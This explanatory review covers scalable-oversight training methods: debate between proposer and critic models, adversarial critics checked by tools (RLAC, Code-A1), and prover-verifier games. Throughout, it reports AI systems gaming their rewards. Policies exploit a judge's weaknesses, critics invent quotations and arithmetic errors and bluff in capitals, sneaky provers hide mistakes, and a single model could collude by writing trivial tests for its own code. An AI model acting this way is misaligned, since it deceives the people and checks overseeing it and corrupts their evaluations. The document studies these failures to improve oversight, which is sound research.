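The 45% is a rough figure, based on three runs with the judge alone, four with debate and one with RLVR. If debate's peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 73.7%, the share recovered would fall to 23%. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they warn that this is overconfident because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

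The extra two points are a modest gain for a more complicated method, but debate had a larger benefit later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising. With debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed there.

A developer with an answer key could stop the judge-only run at its peak and lose only those two points. Without the key, the developer would see the reward still rising and have no reason to stop, so training could continue until the policy is much worse than at its best. With debate, the stopping point matters much less.

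A win rate can stay steady while both sides keep changing, so the team had proposers and critics face opponents from slightly earlier and later in training. Proposers improved for roughly the first 40% of the run and critics for the first 25%. After that, neither side made consistent progress, and there was no clear sign of the cycling between strategies that Irving and colleagues had worried about in 2018.

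### What the policies learned to write

When trained with the judge alone, the policy learned to add commentary that imitated the judge or an approving critic. About 90% of its responses included such commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one transcript, the judge also accepted an ordinary mathematical mistake. During the day, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The policy's solution was based on the assumption that letter 9 would arrive next and be typed first, and that any of the first seven letters might remain, which gave 2⁷, or 128. The policy stated firmly that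 the answer was correct and easy to follow, and the judge agreed.

But the secretary might have typed letter 9 before lunch, or the boss might deliver it later in the afternoon. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 can go in any of k + 1 positions or be finished already. The right answer is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{7} \binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704$$

A critic could explain this mistake in a couple of sentences. In one transcript from debate training, a critic did something similar. The proposer had worked out a lower bound for a quantity and assumed that the quantity could reach it. The critic pointed out that, at that value, an equation that needed three positive solutions had only one real solution. The judge checked the claim and rejected the answer.

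Proposers trained by debate did not develop the exploits seen with the judge alone, though they still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. The critics learned to point out skipped or unjustified steps. They also learned to quibble, for example about whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but these quibbles won a few votes and rarely a majority. In one transcript, the critic claimed that a correct solution contradicted itself over a special case, but the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

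The critic's main prompt told it to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because confirming them earned little reward. A second prompt, which told the critic to make the strongest case against every solution, led to the same behaviour, so the reward determined how the critic argued under either prompt.

When trained on only a fifth of the problems, policies exploited the judge sooner. The researchers suggest that the judge often has the same weakness across problems, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy can learn an exploit from a few problems and use it on all of them.

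### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues also ran debates before a deliberately weakened judge. They switched off its private reasoning and limited its visible verdict to fewer than 50 words, so that it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the policy quickly exploited this judge. Adding a critic kept the verdicts reliable for longer, and letting the proposer answer the critic helped further.

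When the debate included a rebuttal, training under the weakened judge reached nearly the same accuracy as ordinary debate under the normal judge. The verdicts deteriorated at about the same rate in both cases, though the weakened judge's verdicts were worse from the start. The researchers infer that the rate of decline may matter more than the judge's initial quality. In preliminary runs under the normal judge, adding a rebuttal did not help, because a critic was already enough to keep the verdicts reliable.

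The arguments were less encouraging. When arguing to the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations from the solution and falsely claimed the proposer had misread the problem. The proposer's rebuttals used capital letters, bold type and accusations. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it had a rebuttal to read.

In the untrained debates described earlier, rebuttals hardly ever changed a verdict. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), which summarizes those experiments, also reports that debate helped only judges above a certain level of capability. Flash Lite may have stayed above that level even when handicapped. Rebuttals may also become more useful once training has taught critics to bluff, because the proposer then has more to correct.

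### Debaters told to mislead

In another test, the researchers told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. At first it complied, sometimes clumsily, jumping to an answer that its working did not support or mentioning the instruction in its solution. As training went on, it learned to ignore the instruction. Its accuracy rose to about the same peak as under the normal prompt, both with and without a critic, and the judge again stayed more reliable with debate.

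With the weakened judge, the team also told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The critic invented arithmetic errors throughout training and the judge often accepted them, but the proposer's peak accuracy was about the same as in ordinary debate. According to the researchers, this was because the proposer could win more easily by solving the problem than by defending a wrong answer.

This is a mild test of whether debate can correct a misaligned model, because the bad behaviour comes from a prompt and is not ingrained. The researchers leave bad behaviour learned in earlier training for future work.

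### Changes that did not help

Kenton and colleagues also tried simpler remedies without a critic. In one, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, on the theory that seeing a correct solution would help it spot a wrong one. Policies exploited this judge faster than the ordinary one, because it often chose for reasons other than correctness. In another, the proposer had to write short numbered steps. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster, perhaps because less effort went into the mathematics.

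In preliminary runs by DeepMind, debate with a critic frozen during training did no better than the judge alone. The researchers conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer. In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n experiments, by contrast, an unoptimised critic gave nearly all the benefit. The results may differ because training, unlike selection, can teach a proposer a trick that works on many problems, and a frozen critic cannot adapt to it. This explanation still needs a direct test, since Arcadia Alignment used different models and tasks and the DeepMind runs were preliminary.

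The DeepMind team also investigated why the critic stopped improving so early. It froze the proposer and used the correct answers to reward the critic. The critic learned fairly well when it was rewarded for saying whether a solution was right, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. It could therefore recognise many errors that it could not get the judge to accept. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear signal, or too unlikely to change its initial assessment.

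This second task was harder than ordinary debate in one respect, because the critic had to defend right answers as well as attack wrong ones. Still, if a true objection cannot persuade the judge, a better critic will not improve the reward. That may partly explain why debate levelled off below RLVR, though the researchers say they do not yet understand why it did.

### Better proposals and worse verdicts

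A smaller study by Wells and colleagues (2026), which Kenton and colleagues discuss as concurrent work, had a less reassuring result. It also trained one model as proposer and critic on mathematics problems, with a weaker judge. The proposals became more accurate, and their final accuracy fell between that of a judge-only run and that of RLVR. At the same time, the judge became worse at telling right proposals from wrong ones.

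The critic learned to condemn every proposal, correct or not, in harsh, emotive language, and the judge increasingly rejected correct work. In the four-turn version, the judge's agreement with the true answers dropped sharply after the first 50 training steps. The same trend was slower and smaller with a stronger judge, which was the same model as the debaters.

Proposals can improve even when most of them lose, because the proposer learns from differences between its rewards. Suppose three-quarters of its solutions are right, and the critic's attacks change the judge's verdicts as follows:

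| | Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80% | 40% | 75% |
| After | 20% | 5% | 39% |

The judge is now wrong most of the time, but a right solution still earns 0.15 more than a wrong one on average. After the average reward for the problem is subtracted, right solutions still have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage. The signal is weaker than before, when the difference was 0.40. If the attacks worked equally well against right and wrong solutions, the difference would disappear.

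The two studies set up the contest differently:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the policy's own starting model |
| Problems | Competition-style, with much room to improve | The harder levels of MATH, which the policy could mostly solve |
| Private reasoning | Long | At most 768 tokens |
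| Limit on each critique | 50 to 150 words | At most 768 tokens |
| Last speaker | Critic, or proposer when there is a rebuttal | Critic |
| Judge alone | Accuracy rises, then falls | Accuracy rises |
| Debate | Accuracy rises and holds, with stable verdicts | Accuracy rises, with worsening verdicts |

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve and assess most of them, which they think forced Wells and colleagues to weaken it by cutting its reasoning short. When most proposals are right and the critic has little space to look for real errors, making false accusations may be its easiest way to earn more reward. The DeepMind policy still had much to learn about both solving problems and finding mistakes.

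The length limits probably matter too. A critic with 768 tokens can write several hundred words, and the DeepMind critic also dominated the game when it had no tight limits. The studies agree on this point but differ on how well debate works once the critic is kept from dominating, a case Wells and colleagues did not test.

The evidence is also weaker. The published comparison used one random seed, and the researchers put more work into the debate prompts than into the prompts for the judge-only baseline. That baseline never collapsed, so the study could not show whether debate prevents collapse.

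### Why the critic has the upper hand

In both studies the critic can tailor its attack to a finished solution, while the proposer has to prepare for any objection, including false ones it has no reason to expect. Kenton and colleagues see this as partly intended, since it pushes the proposer towards overwhelmingly convincing solutions. It also means that an easily misled judge will tend to favour the critic.

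The critic gains a further advantage if it speaks last. In the four-turn debates of Wells and colleagues, some critics learned to approve of the proposal in their first critique and attack it in their final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply. Adding a final rebuttal lets the proposer respond, but the proposer can then mislead the judge without the critic being able to reply.

Both sides can also write their last statements at the same time. Carro and colleagues had their untrained debaters write every round this way because earlier research had found that judges can favour the second speaker. A critic still has to see the solution before criticising it, so simultaneous writing can remove only the advantage of having the last word.

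A jury of several different judges might be harder to mislead than a single judge. Carro and colleagues cite a theoretical argument for juries, but none of the ways they tried of combining language-model judges significantly improved accuracy. Their debaters had not been trained to exploit a judge, so the test does not show whether a jury would help during training.

### What word limits buy and what they cost

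When Kenton and colleagues first ran debates without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, the judge tended to side with the longer critique, and the critic soon won on almost every problem. They report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. This fits the arithmetic above. A proposer that loses whatever it writes gets the same reward for right and wrong solutions, so its training no longer favours the right ones.

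Short word limits prevented this. Runs with limits of 50, 100 and 150 words reached similar accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and sometimes dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy held steady. The researchers conclude that, with current models and forms of debate, training will probably end with the players hacking the judge unless something restrains them.

A length limit also limits what the critic can explain. A short critique can point out that someone overlooked letter 9, but it may not have room to show a weak judge why a long case analysis misses one case or why a plausible lemma fails. If the judge cannot follow a compressed objection, it will accept the wrong solution, and training will reward the proposer for subtle mistakes that take the longest to explain. The published runs do not show how often this happened.

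Limits also leave the critic's incentives unchanged. The critic still used bold type and capitals and announced catastrophic flaws while staying within them. Wells and colleagues suggest penalising critics when the proposer can show that their objections are spurious, which would target the behaviour more directly. But someone would have to decide which objections are spurious, and if the same judge does this, the proposer gains a reason to mislead the judge about the critique.

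### Does it matter if the critic lies?

Kenton and colleagues argue that a critic's dishonesty mostly does not matter, since they keep only the proposer's first answer. They want that answer to have survived the strongest available attack, and a critic that had to be fair might hold back an objection that turned out to be right. Their results give this some support, since proposals improved while critics bluffed, and even when the prompt told the critic to deceive the judge.

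But false objections still narrow the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions during training, as in the example above. They can also teach the proposer to avoid attacks instead of mistakes. A proposer might learn to spell out every trivial step or avoid an elegant argument that a critic could easily misrepresent. Its final answers would be as accurate as before, so measuring accuracy would not reveal the change.

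Using one network for both roles raises a further concern. The model that people end up using has spent about half its training learning to persuade a judge that other solutions are wrong, including when they are right. The DeepMind team's main reason for developing debate is that undeserved rewards might make a model misaligned more generally, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found with models that learned to cheat on coding tests. A critic that wins by bluffing also receives undeserved rewards. The DeepMind experiments measured accuracy and the judge's reliability, but not whether the trained model had become less honest in other situations.

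Training the critic as a separate network would keep the behavior it learns out of the final model. It would also stop the two roles from interfering with each other's training, but the weights would need twice as much memory.

The critic's honesty matters more if developers want to use the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could sometimes run the whole debate while a model is in use, to catch bad behaviour. A critic that attacks everything would raise so many false alarms that the real problems it found would be hard to pick out.

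### Beyond mathematics, and the extra cost

All the evidence that debate training improves a model's own answers comes from mathematics, where a judge can often settle an objection by redoing a calculation. If the dispute is about whether an essay is insightful or a policy is fair, the judge has less to check and may depend more on which side sounds convincing. Kenton and colleagues expect that on such tasks judges will find it harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones.

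Mathematics also made the judge's work harder because the judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if the reasoning was poor. After the critic exposed a real gap, the judge might still have to solve the whole problem to check the answer. A rule that rejected any solution with a serious flaw would make more use of debate's supposed strength, narrowing a dispute to a single step.

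To study tasks without answer keys, the DeepMind team proposes training small models and measuring the results with a stronger judge that isn't used in training. This is risky because policies in experiments by Liu and colleagues learned to fool an evaluator they had never trained against. People would need to check at least a sample of the results.

Debate also takes more compute than training with a single judge. Every problem needs a critique as well as a solution, and only half of each batch improves the solutions. To keep training stable with two players, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value, so debate took more steps to reach its peak. Wells and colleagues estimated that one of their much smaller runs, of 100 steps, cost about $250.

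## Critics whose objections are checked by a tool

In debate, a critic earns reward when the judge believes its objection, so it can be rewarded for a false one. Another approach uses a tool instead of a judge. The critic names a specific fault and earns reward only if the tool confirms that the fault exists, however confidently or indignantly the critic argues.

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea in a training method called reinforcement learning with an adversarial critic. The method is meant for responses that must meet many requirements at once, such as a biography in which every claim should be true. Checking every claim takes a lot of work, and checking a program on every possible input is usually impossible.

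### One round of training

In one of the team's examples, the proposer has to write a function for a drawing application. The canvas is a grid of filled and empty pixels, and enlarging it should add empty pixels around the existing drawing. The proposer's program instead creates a blank canvas of the new size, which erases the drawing.

The critic reads the program and writes one test that it predicts the program will fail. Before training, its test enlarged a canvas with no pixels, which the program handles correctly. After training, its test enlarged a completely filled two-by-two canvas to three by three.

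The validator, the tool that checks the critic's test, runs it on a reference solution and on the proposer's program. A reference solution that keeps the drawing returns four filled pixels and five empty ones, while the proposer's program returns nine empty ones. Because the outputs differ, the critic earns 1 and the proposer 0. If they had matched, the critic would have earned 0 and the proposer 1. The critic earns nothing if the reference solution cannot run the test.

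The proposer writes eight programs for each problem, and the critic writes two tests for each program. DPO then trains the proposer to prefer programs that survived over programs that failed, and trains the critic to prefer tests that exposed a fault over tests that did not. The next round uses the updated models, so the critic learns from the proposer's current mistakes.

For biographies, the critic names a sentence and a false claim in it. The validator first checks that the sentence makes the claim, so the critic gains nothing by inventing a quotation, which some of the critics trained by Kenton and colleagues did. It then checks the claim against Wikipedia. In a biography of the Islamic scholar Amina Wadud, the untrained critic denied that Wadud was a prominent scholar based in the United States. The trained critic identified the false claim that Wadud had led a Friday prayer in a major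 American mosque. The prayer took place in a church hall.

### From every criterion to the worst one

The method follows from the requirement that a response meet every criterion. Let R(x, y, c) be 1 if response y to prompt x meets criterion c and 0 if it does not, and let C(x) be the set of all criteria for that prompt. The proposer π should maximise the probability of meeting all of them:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)\Big]$$

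A product of zeros and ones is 1 only if every factor is 1, so it equals the smallest factor:

$$\prod_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c) = \min_{c \in C(x)} R(x,y,c)$$

One unmet criterion is therefore enough to settle the reward, and nobody has to check the rest. Finding it by search is impossible when C(x) contains every input a program might receive, so a critic κ learns to propose it:

$$\max_\pi \, \min_\kappa \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{c \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid x,y)}\big[R(x,y,c)\big]$$

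The two objectives are equal if the critic names an unmet criterion whenever one exists. A real critic sometimes fails to do so, and the proposer's reward is then too high.

A perfect critic would also have a drawback, because it would not reward partial improvement. Suppose a biography makes 30 claims, of which three are false. A critic that picks claims at random gives it an average reward of 0.9, and a perfect critic gives it 0. If the proposer corrects two of the three errors, the random critic's average rises to 0.97, but the perfect critic still gives 0. An imperfect critic can reward the correction because it finds errors more easily when there are more of them. Wu and colleagues faced a related trade-off in choosing how many objections to allow per response. With more objections, fewer responses survive, which leaves the proposer fewer pairs to learn from.

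### Fewer checks for similar accuracy

The team trained Qwen3 models on biographies of 120 people and tested them on 50 others. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter model writing eight sentences per biography. Factual precision is the share of claims that are true, and the other two claim columns show averages per biography.

| Training | Factual precision | True claims | False claims | Validator calls |
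|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.653 | 22.5 | 12.0 | – |
| Reward model | 0.723 | 23.3 | 8.9 | – |
| Checking every claim | 0.867 | 25.1 | 3.8 | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 0.889 | 24.3 | 3.0 | 76,800 |

RLAC makes fewer calls to the checking tool because it checks four objections per biography instead of about 30 claims. With ten biographies for each of 120 people, that is 4,800 calls a round, or 76,800 in 16 rounds. RLAC needed 5.7 times fewer calls than exhaustive checking for eight-sentence biographies, and 4.4 times fewer for four-sentence biographies, which contain about 17 claims. These counts exclude the compute used to run and train the critic.

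The lead in precision is less certain than the saving. Wu and colleagues repeated the eight-sentence experiment three times with a 4-billion-parameter model, and RLAC averaged 0.831 against 0.793 for exhaustive checking. The standard deviation was about 0.016 for each, close to the 0.022 lead in the table. They report no repeated runs for the larger model. The fact-checking system FactScore supplied both the training verdicts and the test scores, so the test could not show whether the policies had learned to exploit FactScore's mistakes.

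Exhaustive checking can count the same fact more than once in the reward, because the program that first splits the text into claims can produce overlapping ones. One sentence about the singer and actor Aaron Kwok can yield "is a singer", "is a Hong Kong singer" and "is a renowned Hong Kong singer", so the fact that he is a singer counts three times.

On programming tasks, the team compared RLAC with reinforcement learning on a fixed set of tests and with training against a reward model. The scores are percentages averaged over several benchmarks.

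| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B Base | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Fixed tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC used 2,000 problems and about 192,000 test runs, while training on fixed tests used about 22,000 problems and 7.86 million test runs. Running a test takes little compute, so the savings matter less than the finding that a few well-chosen tests improved the policy at least as much as a large fixed set. But the margins are under a point, and fixed tests did better on some of the benchmarks.

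### Whether the critic has to keep learning

Wu and colleagues tested how much the critic's training matters by freezing the critic and training only the proposer. In the programming experiment, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real fault fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The frozen critic had begun to repeat its earlier tests with small variations. The policy trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1% of the HumanEval programming problems, against 93.3% with the trained critic, a difference of two problems out of 164. The fall in detection is better evidence that a frozen critic becomes less useful.

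On biographies, the 4-billion-parameter model reached slightly higher precision with the frozen critic than with the trained one, 0.825 against 0.817. But the policy facing the frozen critic learned to write less, and made 17.8 true claims per biography, down from 19.6 before training. The policy facing the trained critic made 21.6. Late in training, about 81% of the frozen critic's objections failed, compared with about 60% of the trained critic's.

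In *Code-A1*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) independently trained a similar pair of models for programming. Their critic earns reward for tests that the proposer's program fails, and each test's expected output comes from a known correct solution. With 7-billion-parameter models, the proposer averaged 70.7% on three benchmarks, compared with 70.4% after training on human-written tests and 68.4% before training.

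The proposer, which writes programs, and the critic, which writes tests, are separate networks to prevent collusion. A single model that reads its own program can write trivial tests for it, because the reward it gains for passing makes up for what it loses for weak testing. Hiding the program from the critic would also prevent this, but then the critic couldn't look for flaws in that particular program. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, hiding it lowered the proposer's average from 57.0% to 55.0%.

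Code-A1 also stores tests that earlier programs failed and reruns them later, so that the proposer does not reintroduce old bugs. Without the stored tests, the same small proposer averaged 55.8%.

The critic's reward has to balance difficulty against validity. When one team rewarded only validity, the critic wrote trivial tests, and when it rewarded only difficulty, training became unstable. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (2026) uses a stricter rule, rewarding a test only if the reference solution passes it and the targeted program gives a wrong answer, crashes or runs out of time.

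### Prover–verifier games

An earlier method kept a model as the judge but used known answers to train it to resist persuasion. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large OpenAI model, the prover, to solve school mathematics problems. They trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to score how likely each solution was to be correct.

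The same prover plays two roles under different prompts. In the helpful role it should write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role it should write wrong ones that do. Let V′ be the verifier's score for a solution minus the average score for solutions to the same problem in the same role. The prover's reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution suits the role} \\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not} \\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0 \end{cases}$$

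A convincing mistake therefore costs the helpful prover more the more convincing it is.

After each round, the researchers train a new verifier on solutions that include the latest sneaky ones, so a trick that worked once becomes a labelled example of a wrong solution. They aim for completeness and soundness, though they could only approximate both. Completeness means that the helpful prover solves every problem and the verifier accepts its solutions. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover trained to fool it.

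The sneaky prover's tricks became subtler in later rounds. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. In an early round, the prover reasoned correctly until the last step, where it calculated 5 × 9 as 36. Two rounds later, its arithmetic was right, but it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three.

The game was meant to make solutions easier for people to check. Contractors had 45 seconds to judge each one. When the team trained the prover only to get correct answers, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors when judging those solutions as when judging less optimised ones. After the helpful prover had trained in the game, people judged its solutions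 about as accurately as the starting model's, even though the prover had become much better at mathematics. They also became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though that finding comes from a pilot study with possible design flaws.

The game made solutions clearer but improved accuracy only about half as much as training for correctness alone, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give the accuracies as 60% for the game and 80% for correctness training. To avoid the shortfall, they proposed training one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution in a form that a verifier can check. In their experiment with smaller models, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the rewritten solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They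 did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

The verifier's size also mattered. Kirchner and colleagues got good results with verifiers pretrained with roughly a thousandth to a sixtieth of the prover's compute. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become harder to fool. The method also requires known answers throughout training. Where those exist, RLVR can already reward correctness, so the game mainly contributes solutions that people can follow.

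### Tasks without a tool

Many tasks have no tool that can confirm an objection. In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) applied RLAC to four such tasks, with a frozen language model as the validator. RLAC raised the untrained model's scores by 1.5 points on people's intentions, 2.3 on sentiment and 10.6 on following a user's preferences, but lowered its score by 1.2 on recognising humour. Their own method, which looks for evidence that favours one interpretation over another, scored higher than RLAC on all four tasks.

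*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) instead rewards a critic when the policy follows its advice and the revised response improves on the point the critic raised. This method still needs a judge of improvement, and if that judge is another language model, the policy and critic can both learn to exploit it.

### When the tool is wrong

*Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that a policy learns from an automatic check only if the check accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Wu and colleagues tested the borderline case, where the check accepts both equally often, by replacing their validator's verdicts with random ones. Factual precision ended at 0.607, slightly below the untrained model's 0.619.

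Above that threshold, the kind of error matters. Egashira, Vero, Dekoninck and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that when a check consistently accepted certain wrong answers, the results ranged from stalled progress to a collapse in performance. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and concluded that the most important question is whether the policy can learn to trigger the error. An adversarial critic can also exploit the opposite error. If the validator rejects true claims that are missing from Wikipedia, the critic can earn reward by objecting to them, and the proposer may learn to leave them out.

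RLAC's programming validator was also weak because it relied on reference solutions written by a model. The dataset contained none, so Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct wrote them, and the team kept only those that passed the original tests. If a reference solution also erased the drawing when it enlarged the canvas, the outputs would match and the critic's objection would fail. Using GPT-4o's reference solutions instead changed the average score only from 56.6% to 56.5%, so the result did not depend on one family of models, though two models can still misread a problem in the same way.

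Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, measured the harm that bad tests can do even when a tool runs them correctly. One model wrote a test for each of a set of real software bugs, and another revised its repair in response to the test. Without tests, the second model fixed 61.2% of the bugs. Tests from an untrained Qwen model lowered this to 57.3%, while tests from GPT-5.6 raised it to 65.3%. The Qwen model's tests rejected the faulty program and accepted the known repair for only 22.2% of the bugs, compared with 87.8% for GPT-5.6's tests.

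### Faults that no test covers

Even correct tests can leave important behaviour unchecked. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs, GPT-5.6's success rate rose only from 61.6% to 62.3% when it used tests it had written, but to 73.4% with feedback from the benchmark's hidden tests. Tao and colleagues suspect that the model's tests covered too little, because a repair on SWE-bench Pro must pass an average of 14 tests for the reported bug, compared with three on the easier set. Formal proof has a similar gap. Gupta and Joshi point out that a proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement expresses the intended problem.

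In the biography experiments, the validator could test only the claims a biography made, so it could not penalise a biography for leaving out what the person was famous for. The policy trained with a frozen critic raised its precision partly by writing less. A critic could earn reward for pointing out an omission only if someone first specified what the biography should contain.
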